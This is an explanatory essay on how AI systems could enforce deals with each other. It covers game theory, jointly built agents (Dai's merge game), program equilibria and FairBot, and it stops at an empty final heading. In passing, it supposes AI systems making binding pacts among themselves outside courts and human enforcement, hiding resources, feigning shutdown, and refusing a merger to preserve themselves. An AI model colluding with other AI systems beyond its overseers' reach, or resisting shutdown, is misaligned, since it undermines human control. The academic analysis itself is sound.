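# How AI systems could enforce deals with each other: jointly built third agents and gradual transfers of power

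## Why might two AI systems fail to keep a deal that both want?

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial agents with different goals can still reach results that suit all of them. One of its problems is enforcement. Two AI systems may find a deal that would leave each better off if both kept it, yet each may have good reason to expect the other to break it. These systems could be fairly ordinary programs that trade on behalf of two companies. Much of the writing on the subject is about a more speculative case, in which several very capable systems have goals of their own, none is strong enough to rule the rest, and nobody above them can make them keep a deal. Two proposals recur for that case. The systems could jointly build a third agent with the power to carry out the deal, or they could hand over resources so gradually that no system ever gains by cheating. Both proposals address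 a problem that game theorists worked out for people and states decades earlier.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version about trade. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would rather have two caps than one.

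Suppose each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2. If they swap, each ends up with 2. If both keep what they have, each stays at 1. If Bill keeps his cap while Rose hands hers over, Bill has both caps, worth 3, and Rose has nothing. Put two AI systems in place of Bill and Rose, and computing time and data in place of the caps, and the numbers can stay as they are (A's payoff comes first):

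| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, so game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. B's position is the same, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six recent language models a one-shot dilemma with these payoffs, and the models defected throughout.

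Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of what each player will do, such that each player's predicted strategy is the best one for that player if the others behave as predicted. If the players all believed any other prediction, at least one of them would have a reason to act differently. For example, if A and B both believed that both would cooperate, each would have a reason to defect and collect 3.

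A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Here the security level is 1, because defecting guarantees 1, cooperating guarantees only 0, and choosing at random between the two guarantees less than 1. Neither party would accept a deal that promised it less than 1, and B's worst punishment can only hold A's payoff down to 1.

Two AI systems can fail to keep a deal that both want even when their goals mostly agree. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker half. Each agent sets the quality of its own half, from 0 to 7, and each cares about the overall quality, as the users do. The agent with the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, which the two share if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops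 to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other then has reason to drop to 5, and the undercutting continues until both reach 0. This is the only equilibrium, and in it each agent gets 2 and the service is worthless. With more quality levels, the same collapse occurs even when the agents' goals are arbitrarily close to the users'.

### Promises, commitment and trust

Talking doesn't help the two systems in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither side lacks any information. Suppose A promises to cooperate. B's best reply is to defect whether or not it believes the promise, and if A keeps it, defecting gives B a payoff of 3. The promise doesn't change A's payoffs either, so A still does best by defecting.

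A commitment does change the table. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or brings a loss. In the game above, the loss need not be large. If A forfeits a bond whenever it defects, its payoffs from defecting (3 and 1) both fall by the value of the bond, and cooperating becomes the better choice once the bond is worth more than 1.

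An AI system can be committed to a deal without being trusted, because commitment is a fact about the party that makes a promise and trust is a belief held by the party that receives it. The system might be unable to break its word but gain nothing from this, because the other side can't tell. Another system might win trust and then cheat. A deal therefore needs a credible commitment, which is a promise that the other side has good reason to believe because breaking it is impossible or would not benefit the party that made it.

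Even a credible commitment has to have the right form. If A commits to cooperate unconditionally, B does best by defecting, which earns it 3. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the dilemma disappears if one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. B then gets 2 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. To make such a commitment, A, or whatever acts on A's behalf, needs a way to condition its move on B's, and much of the later theory is about how to arrange this.

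The party that cannot make a binding promise is often the one that suffers most from being unable to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. Both men want the release, and the prisoner would gladly promise never to inform on the kidnapper, but nothing would hold him to that promise once he was free. The two may search desperately for a way to make it binding and not find one.

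### Why rational parties fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, examined the same problem between states. War harms both sides, so there ought to be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In his example, two parties dispute $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational parties might still fail to settle.

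One reason is private information. If two sides are dividing $100 and each is so sure of winning a fight that it values the fight at $80, no division will satisfy both. Fully rational parties with the same evidence would not disagree like this, so at least one must know something that the other doesn't. Every party gains by seeming stronger than it is, so a bare claim of strength isn't credible, and proving the claim can weaken the party that makes it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan knew much more than Russia did about both sides' forces. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its army was, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

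The other explanation is the inability to commit, which can prevent a deal even when the parties know everything about each other. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The $100 dispute can show the same problem if a surprise attack succeeds three times in four. Striking first is then worth 75 − 20 = $55, so a peaceful split would have to give each side at least $55 to keep it from attacking. That adds up to $110, more than the $100 in dispute, so no split can prevent an attack, even though half each is better for both than the $30 they can expect from an open fight. Repeated play, the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma, doesn't help the gunslingers, because the first betrayal kills the victim.

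Fearon doubts that many wars began in such a stark way, and observes that leaders did not reason like this even in July 1914. He gives more weight to shifts in power. Suppose A and B both want a prize that yields 1 a year forever, and each values a year's yield at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the whole prize. A and B are evenly matched this year, but from next year on A would have a 90% chance of winning. War now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to B. Both would prefer an even split forever, which is worth 5 to each. Next year, however, war will be worth nothing to B (a tenth of 10, minus the 1 lost by fighting). A will then be able to demand the entire prize, and it cannot commit now to not doing so. The most A can offer B in the meantime is this year's whole yield of 1, so B attacks now. AI systems that improve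 at different speeds could easily end up in this position, and the one about to fall behind would have the stronger motive to strike.

Fearon also mentions a third possibility, goods that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but finds it less persuasive. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are commitment problems too, because parties who could bind themselves to accept the result would toss a coin for the throne rather than fight.

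Even systems far more intelligent than people may not escape these problems. In the discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because they could predict the outcome, divide the resources to match and avoid the losses of fighting. An agent with a secret advantage could reveal it under an agreed procedure, provided that the other had first bound itself to compensate it for whatever it revealed. Others objected that even a hint that a secret weapon exists weakens it, and that it isn't clear that great intelligence brings the ability to commit. The second objection seems stronger, because the procedure for revealing secrets works only if the parties can already make binding promises, and whether they can is the question at issue.

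Each AI system may be unable to tell whether the other will keep the deal. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that early writers on AI safety often pictured advanced systems as elegant programs that any equally clever program could inspect. If future systems instead resemble today's neural networks, they may be as opaque to one another as people are. They might even be worse than people at recognising honesty, since humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together.

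### Courts, and what AI systems might do without them

People seldom notice everyday commitment problems because institutions have solved most of them. Credit cards and consumer protection laws exist partly for this purpose. *The Economics of Contract* describes what hiring a builder would be like without enforceable contracts. If the owner pays the $100,000 price in advance, the builder may disappear. If payment is due when the house is finished, the owner can then insist on a lower price, because the house stands on the owner's land and the builder's only alternative is to tear it down.

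Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right is useful because a firm that no one can sue will have trouble borrowing. He says this kind of enforcement requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is warranted. A voter cannot make the sale of a vote in a secret ballot binding, however strong the courts are, because nobody can check how the voter voted.

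Some AI systems might be able to use human courts. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib argues for giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people, because this would reduce the risk of their attacking humanity. The same rights would presumably let two AI systems take a dispute with each other to court. But a court can only enforce a judgment against a party that the state can coerce. Leskelä considers a future in which no AI system has a decisive advantage over the others and no outside rule of law binds them all, which is roughly the position states are in now. Well before that point, courts could fail because breaches go undetected. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of software agents that can hide what they do and that their operators can run from a distance and delete at will, which would make them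 hard to sue.

Parties without a court have to enforce their own deals. They can try direct cooperation, without a third agent, in which each relies on the prospect of future dealings, on the other's reputation, or on reading the other's program before acting. Or they can build a joint agent, which they design together and give the power to carry out their deal. Wei Dai (2008) arrived at this idea by comparing AI systems with corporations in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Two firms that want to cooperate can trade, and bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which avoids some of those costs but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners' interests. For AI systems, merging would mean something like creating a third AI, and Dai suggested that they might find merging much more attractive than firms do.

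The remaining possibility is a gradual handover, in which each side transfers resources or power in many small steps and takes each step only if the other has kept pace. Schelling describes two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. If one pays first, the other is tempted to cheat. If they split the million into many small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time.

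Any device strong enough to hold a party to its promises may also hold it to its threats. Schelling treats promises and threats as different aspects of a single tactic, and the two can be hard to separate in practice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, where extortion is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", committed the country to a threat. It existed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated, and once triggered, there would have been little chance of stopping it.

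## How would two AI systems build a third agent to carry out their deal?

The proposal developed over about a year. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists two messages that Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list, "prove your source code" on 14 July 2008 and "trade or merge?" two days later, and a LessWrong post on AI cooperation from 31 July 2009. Dai was already known for work in cryptography, including b-money, a digital cash scheme that the Bitcoin white paper later cited.

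### One check instead of many

Dai thought merging would suit AI systems better than firms because AI systems could avoid ongoing supervision afterwards. Parties that keep trading keep incurring transaction costs, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids these problems, but merged firms still have to supervise their staff. Two AI systems would choose the goals of the agent that replaced them, so they would need to check only once, during construction, that it would pursue what they had agreed on.

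Dai expected this check to be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI runs. An existing AI controls its own hardware, so it could show an inspector one program while running another. Both parties can watch a new machine being built from the first component.

The single check has to be very good, though, because two systems that have merged can't withdraw or undo a flaw they overlooked. A trader who catches a partner cheating can stop trading, and may have lost only one deal. Merging is better than repeated trading only if the check takes few resources and is almost certain to catch any flaw.

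If it is, Dai suggested, any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might all agree to adopt a common goal, with a trusted third party verifying that each had done so. But Dai saw that this process could stall once only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Those two groups would need a way to check each other directly.

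### From proving a program to building one together

Suppose A wants to convince B that it runs a certain program. A can easily send B a copy, but the copy is no evidence of what A's hardware is doing. *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a LessWrong discussion, opens by asking what further information could provide that evidence. Tim Freeman's answer was that A should agree to be replaced. A and B jointly monitor the construction of a new machine, and both see that it will run the program. A then shuts down and gives the new machine all its resources. B knows what program the new machine runs because it watched the machine being built.

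In the comments under *Freaky Fairness*, a 2009 LessWrong post about programs that can read each other, Dai observed that two systems could merge by changing only the end of Freeman's procedure. In this version, B also shuts down and gives its resources to the new machine, which runs a program both parties chose. Dai coined the term "secure joint construction" for the underlying technique, in which the parties build a machine while all of them watch, so each knows what program it runs.

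Dai later illustrated the idea with two people who jointly program a robot, hand it everything they own and then die. Neither can back out of the deal, and no judge has to enforce it. Dai wanted only to "eliminate courts, not bargaining". He also conjectured that agents could achieve exactly the same cooperation by merging as by reading each other's programs.

### The procedure step by step

The two systems first bargain over a design. A proposes a program for the joint agent, B replies with a counterproposal, and they continue until they agree. Nothing they say at this stage is binding. Dai assumed that the parties have some way to reach an agreement. One critic objected that reaching an agreement means solving a bargaining problem, so a theory can't assume an agreement without explaining how the bargaining is solved. The objection is fair, because Dai's proposal doesn't predict which deal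 the parties will strike. But they will need a way to enforce whatever deal they reach, so a theory of enforcement can be useful before anyone has a theory of bargaining.

Next, the two systems build the agent. In a later version of the procedure, described in the discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, they build it at a site they both monitor. The agent controls nothing yet, so either system can still withdraw and lose only its share of the building costs.

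Then they transfer their resources to the joint agent. This is the first step with a real risk, since one party may hand over everything while the other hands over nothing. The later version reduces the risk by making the transfer gradual. Dai's own solution, described below, was a clause in the joint agent's program.

Finally, the two original systems shut down. A critic of the later version pointed out that a simultaneous shutdown invites cheating, because one side can stay switched on. That system can do little harm if it really gave up everything in the previous step, but it can do a great deal if it kept a hidden data centre. A contributor to *How could AIs see each other's source code?* thought the originals wouldn't need to shut down at all, since the joint agent would outcompete them. That seems right only if the joint agent has received nearly everything they had.

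Instead of merging completely, as in Dai's procedure, two systems could build a joint agent with a smaller job. They could give it only the computing time and data that their deal concerns, and keep the rest. The same contributor compared joint agents to the organisations that people set up together. For example, two founders of a society write a memorandum of association, and the society then acts with some independence from both. States do something similar when they fund and supervise the United Nations. Another participant replied that the United Nations can't enforce much, and that its members' negotiated interests count only while cooperation already suits them. The United Nations is weak in this way because its members keep their own armies, so a joint agent has to control whatever a party would use to break the deal.

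### The merge game

When one participant in the *Freaky Fairness* discussion wanted a model definite enough to program in Python, Dai replied with an imaginary construction service. Each player sends the service a string of text, and the service builds one machine for each distinct string, which it runs as its program. Each player may then transfer its resources to its machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can send a program that cooperates if both have sent it and transferred their resources, and otherwise defects. If both do so, a single machine plays both sides and each player gets 2. If B sends a different program, A's machine defects and B gets at most 1.

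In the discussion of Dai's July 2009 post, two participants worked out the mathematics of a simpler version, the merge game, which can be built from any two-player game. Each player submits a plan, which gives a move for each player, and a fallback, which gives only its own move. If the two plans are identical, the joint agent carries them out; otherwise, each player plays its fallback. Plans and fallbacks can both involve chance.

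In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A and B both submit the plan "both cooperate" and the fallback "defect". The plans match, so each gets 2. If B changes only its fallback, the plans still match and the payoffs stay the same. If B changes its plan, A falls back on defecting, and B gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. B therefore can't gain by submitting something else, and neither can A, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In the ordinary dilemma, B could get 3 by defecting while A cooperated, but here A cooperates only under a plan that also fixes B's move.

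A plan can be the outcome of an equilibrium exactly when it gives each player, on average, at least its security level, which is the payoff the player can guarantee itself.

No equilibrium can give a player less than its security level. If a plan would give A less than that, A could submit a plan that doesn't match B's and choose as its fallback the move that guarantees its security level. A would then do better whatever B's fallback was.

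Suppose a plan gives each player at least its security level, both players submit it, and each chooses the fallback that holds the other's payoff down as far as possible. If A submits a different plan, it has to play against B's fallback and gets no more than its security level. The original plan gives A at least that much, so A has no reason to change, and neither does B.

The second half relies on B being able to hold A down to exactly the payoff that A can guarantee. Without chance this can fail. Suppose these are A's payoffs in some other game:

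| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 3 | 1 |
| **A plays down** | 2 | 4 |

If A must pick one move and stick to it, the most it can guarantee itself is 2, by playing down. But B can't hold A to 2 with a fixed fallback, because A can get 3 by playing up against left, or 4 by playing down against right. So B could not enforce a plan that gave A, say, 2.2, even though that is more than A can guarantee itself.

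The gap disappears if the players can choose their moves at random. If A plays up half the time, it averages 2.5 against either of B's moves. If B plays left three times in four, A averages 2.5 whichever move it chooses (¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1 for up, ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 4 for down). By the minimax theorem, the two numbers are equal in every finite two-player game with random moves. *Freaky Fairness* applies this theorem to a game with almost the same values. One of the participants who worked out the merge game at first missed this and thought that a plan had to give each player the larger amount it could get by moving second.

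Chance is also useful in a joint agent's plans. Suppose A and B both want something that they can't divide, like the throne in the earlier discussion of war. If each flips its own coin to decide whether to claim it, both will claim it a quarter of the time, and neither will a quarter of the time. A joint agent can flip one coin to decide both moves, so that exactly one party gets the prize. The first version of the merge game excluded such plans, and the participants widened the definition to include them. Dai agreed, seeing no reason why the parties couldn't program a joint machine this way.

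Everything above assumes two players. With more, the remaining players may have to coordinate to punish whoever breaks away. *Freaky Fairness* gives a general rule for doing this among programs that read each other, but according to a later note on the post, a reader found a mistake that made the result much less widely applicable.

### Too many possible deals

The equilibrium result suggests that the parties can enforce a deal, but it leaves them many to choose from. Suppose A proposes that the joint agent roll a die. On a roll of 1 to 4 both cooperate, and on a 5 or 6 only B does. A gets an average of ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 3 = 7/3, and B gets ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 0 = 4/3. B would much prefer the even deal, in which each gets 2. But if A has submitted this plan with "defect" as its fallback, B can only accept the plan and get 4/3 or refuse and get 1, so it does better to accept.

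A could push further. If the joint agent has B cooperate alone half the time and both players cooperate the other half, A averages 2.5 and B averages 1, the least B has reason to accept. The total also drops, from 4 under the even deal to 3.5. The merge game allows this. It also has an equilibrium in which both players submit the plan "both defect", and the joint agent carries out the outcome they built it to avoid.

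The parties may also fail to agree. Suppose A submits the plan "only B cooperates", B submits "only A cooperates", and both have "defect" as their fallback. The plans differ, so both defect and each gets 1. If A submitted B's plan instead, A would cooperate alone and get 0. The same is true for B, so neither gains by switching, and the failure to agree is an equilibrium.

Milder demands cause a different problem. Suppose A insists on a split that gives A 7/3 and B 4/3, while B insists on the reverse. This deadlock isn't an equilibrium, since either party could get 4/3 instead of 1 by switching to the other's plan. But if both switch at once, their plans still differ and each still gets 1. The parties therefore have to settle on a single plan before they submit anything, which is why Dai's procedure starts with bargaining.

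The fallbacks can cause a more serious problem. One of the participants noted that a fallback only has to bring the other player down to its security level, however much it hurts the player who uses it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest fallback is to defect, which each player would do anyway. But if the game had a third move, "wreck", that left both players with 0 whatever the other did, each player's security level would fall to 0. B could then propose that the joint agent have both players cooperate a third of the time, and have A cooperate while B defects the rest of the time. A would get 2/3 and B would get 8/3. A could have expected 1 from mutual defection with no joint agent and no threats, but if B's fallback is to wreck, A's best response is to accept, because refusing would leave it with 0.

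This plan is an equilibrium, but it is extortion and not a deal in any useful sense. B never has to carry out the threat as long as A gives in. If A refused, B would harm itself by wrecking, and would do it only because the merge game binds each player to the fallback it submitted. Real systems might not be bound this way before the joint agent exists, so equilibria that depend on fallbacks that harm the player using them deserve less confidence than the simple one in the prisoner's dilemma.

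### How to transfer first without losing

In the merge game, submitting a plan binds a player to it. Real systems would have to build the joint agent and then give it their resources. In the 2009 discussion, a critic considered systems that rebuild themselves separately and argued that one side would have to go first. The critic compared the problem to two people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three.

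Dai's answer was to write a fallback into the joint agent's program. If B fails to transfer, the joint agent acts exactly as A would have acted. If A fails to transfer, it acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the deal only if both have transferred. In the prisoner's dilemma, each system would defect if left to itself, so the payoffs are as follows (A's first):

| | B transfers | B holds back |
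|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A transfers and B doesn't. Under the clause, the joint agent uses A's resources as A would have, so it defects. B's best reply is also to defect, and A gets 1, the same as if it had held back. If B does transfer, A gets 2 by transferring and 1 by holding back. So A never loses by transferring and sometimes gains. Without the clause, a joint agent that started cooperating as soon as it had A's resources would leave A with 0 whenever B held back, and neither side would want to go first. With the clause, neither side loses by transferring alone, but neither gains, so both could still hold back.

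The clause may also help against extortion. A joint agent that acts as B would have acted will not wreck anything unless B would have. A party that refuses to transfer then ends up roughly where it would have been with no deal, so it will accept only plans that promise at least that much. Dai also noted that the parties could have the joint agent carry out their merge-game fallbacks whenever someone failed to transfer, which would leave the equilibrium result unchanged. Those fallbacks would bring back the threats. The parties therefore have to negotiate what the joint agent does after a refusal as well as what it does when everyone complies.

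For the clause to work, the joint agent must be able to act as well as A would have. A might therefore have to put its decision-making methods, and perhaps its private knowledge, into a machine that B is inspecting. A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* raised this difficulty about a related scheme, saying that a system that reveals its successor's program may also reveal everything it had been hiding. If B then refuses to transfer, A has lost its secrets, although its resources are still at work.

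The clause makes the transfer safe only if control passes without a gap, or if neither side can exploit the gap. If A's position worsens during the transfer, having the joint agent act as A would have acted is worth less than before. In Fearon's example of a surprise attack that succeeds three times in four, a transfer that left A's defences idle for even a short time would give B an opportunity to attack, and no instruction to the joint agent could make up for that afterwards.

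### What the proposal takes for granted

Dai acknowledged that the argument assumes the necessary technology exists. Both parties must be able to watch the construction closely enough to be sure what program the machine runs. A critic noted that this could take a lot of resources, or be impossible for systems so far apart that the speed of light limits their contact, and Dai agreed. The parties must also understand the program, because otherwise they can agree to merge and be wrong about what the resulting agent will do.

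The joint agent has to be able to tell whether each party has transferred its resources, and the transfer has to be irreversible. This is harder for some assets, such as the privileges and obligations involving outsiders mentioned by the critic who raised the problem of going first. A party can't hand these over in pieces, and they may not pass to a successor at all unless someone designed them to.

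Hidden resources are probably the weakest point. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* worried that one side could secretly build a second agent loyal only to itself, or could pretend to shut down. The participant thought the joint agent only moves the original problem, because the parties must now trust a machine instead of a promise. This seems too pessimistic about the machine itself, since B can examine its program before handing over anything and can't examine a promise about future conduct in the same way. But the objection holds for whatever A has kept elsewhere, which even a perfect inspection of the joint agent would not reveal.

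The original systems also have to be willing to stop existing. Dai limited the claim to AI systems that don't mind merging or being rebuilt, and a critic doubted that minds other than machines would accept such a merger. A system that values its survival for its own sake might refuse a merger even if it would achieve more of everything else the system wants.

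## Does a joint agent achieve anything that direct cooperation cannot?

Merging is a demanding step for two AI systems, so it matters whether they could enforce the same deals while staying separate. Repeated dealings can be enough when no single deal is too large. For a deal that happens only once, the systems would have to read each other's programs. According to game theory, two systems that can do this reliably can enforce any outcome that a joint agent could. The joint agent's advantages are practical, and most come from having a single new machine to check.

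### Repeated dealings

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before, and each round is followed by another with probability p. Both use a strategy called "grim trigger", which means that each cooperates until the other defects and then always defects.

Counting the current round, the players can expect 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) rounds. If both keep cooperating, A expects a total of 2/(1 − p). If A defects now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, and it can expect p/(1 − p) later rounds. Cooperating is at least as good if

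2/(1 − p) ≥ 3 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2p, so p must be at least 1/2. If p is 0.9, A expects 20 from cooperating and 12 from defecting. If p is 0.2, A expects 2.5 from cooperating and 3.25 from defecting, so it defects.

The "folk theorem" of repeated games generalises this. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), patient players can sustain any average payoffs the original game can produce, as long as each gets at least its security level. A joint agent's plans must meet the same condition in the merge game. So in theory, two patient systems with a long future together don't need a joint agent.

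Cooperation is harder to sustain in a single decisive deal. Suppose the stakes in this round are k times as large as in every later round. If A defects now, it gains k but then loses 1 in each later round, so it cooperates only if p/(1 − p) is at least k. This means p must be at least 1/2 if k is 1, as before, but at least 100/101, or about 99%, if k is 100. If the victim of a betrayal can't retaliate, like Fearon's gunslingers, no value of p is high enough. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war, which countries would fight only once.

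Cooperation that relies on repeated interaction can also collapse suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so that third parties also stop cooperating with the defector. In experiments, as the parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped abruptly from all the players to none.

### Programs that cooperate with their copies

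For one-time deals, Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each deciding how to spend its last $10,000. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and doesn't care about the other town's streets. If both fight global warming, each gets 2 + 2 = 4 per dollar. If both clean streets, each gets 3. If only one cleans streets, it gets 3 + 2 = 5 and the other gets 2. Subtracting 2 from each of these totals gives the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma between A and B.

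Now suppose AI systems manage the funds and both funds publish the systems' code. Each fund can then choose a program that reads the other fund's program before deciding where to give. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game, in which the players choose programs instead of moves. The idea dates from about 1984, and Oesterheld says in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that researchers have since reinvented it about three times. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named it in 2004.

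The simplest working program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, each gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to change.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for games like this, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates it. Programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least its security level. This makes uneven deals possible here too. In an example that Oesterheld gave Filan, one program always cooperates while the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the second player averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The first averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is still more than the 1 it would get from mutual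 defection.

Comparing programs character by character can make a deal fail over harmless differences. If one programmer types an extra space, both programs defect. The same happens if one writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two funds might also need quite different code because they support different causes.

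Looser comparisons can be easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs checked whether their opponent contained a particular word. He thought the winner had contained the words they looked for and defected anyway.

### Programs that look for a proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

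Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. This outcome is not obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So no consistent system can prove it for every statement, even though its proofs are supposed to establish truths.

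For the two FairBots, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. This follows from the code of the two programs, and the argument can be carried out within the formal system. The system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

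Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues point out that the argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written. Two FairBots therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms.

The outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove. Consider a program that defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. This is FairBot with the two moves exchanged, so although it sounds friendlier, two copies of it prove that they will both defect, and they do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the same symmetry in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* to work out what happens when this program meets FairBot. Exchanging the two moves turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves.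 No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects, while the other program cooperates and gets 0.

FairBot as described might search forever, so a real program would have to limit the length of the proofs it checks. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is large enough. If the limit is too small, neither finds a proof, so both defect. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the theory of these limited programs by computer, but nobody has a good estimate of how long the proofs need to be, which Levine (2026) lists as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*.

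The more serious practical difficulty is that the other program may be a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program could run the other program and copy its move, instead of proving what it will do. This works if only one side does it, but if both do, A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and neither finishes.

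*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with a small change. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain, but each link has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain therefore ends eventually, and each program in it copies the cooperation of the one it simulated.

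A defector can exploit the outright cooperation, so ε can't be too large. A player that always defects against this program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1 + 2ε. Cooperating would give it 2, so it gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/2. If ε is 1%, the defector averages only 1.02. But a smaller ε means longer chains of simulations. Two such programs run an average of 99 nested simulations before they stop if ε is 1%, and only one if ε is 1/2.

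This limit on ε matches the threshold for cooperation in the repeated game. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each simulation acts as an imaginary earlier round, so a single encounter works like a repeated game in which the chance of another round is 1 − ε. Cooperation therefore requires 1 − ε to be at least 1/2, just as it required p to be at least 1/2 in the real repeated game.

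*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that programs that prove and programs that simulate also cooperate with each other. If there were a proof that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot would find it and cooperate. The simulating program would then cooperate too, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if the statement "the simulating program cooperates" has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it therefore has a proof. The program that cooperates only with its copies cooperates with neither of them.

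Simulation has problems when there are more than two players. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate defects, he takes 14. The other two can stop him only if they both hire a lawyer, and then all three get 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects at random three times in four. The other two programs can detect this by simulating the first. But if every program draws its own random numbers, each of the two responds at most three-quarters of the time, and they respond together only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75, so it gains by defecting. Cooper and colleagues proved that programs relying on simulation alone can't sustain full cooperation in this game unless they share a source of random numbers.

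A joint agent could easily get all the pirates to cooperate. They would give it the plan "everyone cooperates" and make hiring a lawyer each pirate's fallback, and any pirate who refused to join would get 9 instead of 10. Programs that compare their text could also achieve cooperation. The problem arises only with simulation, and a shared source of randomness removes it.

### Is reading programs as powerful as merging?

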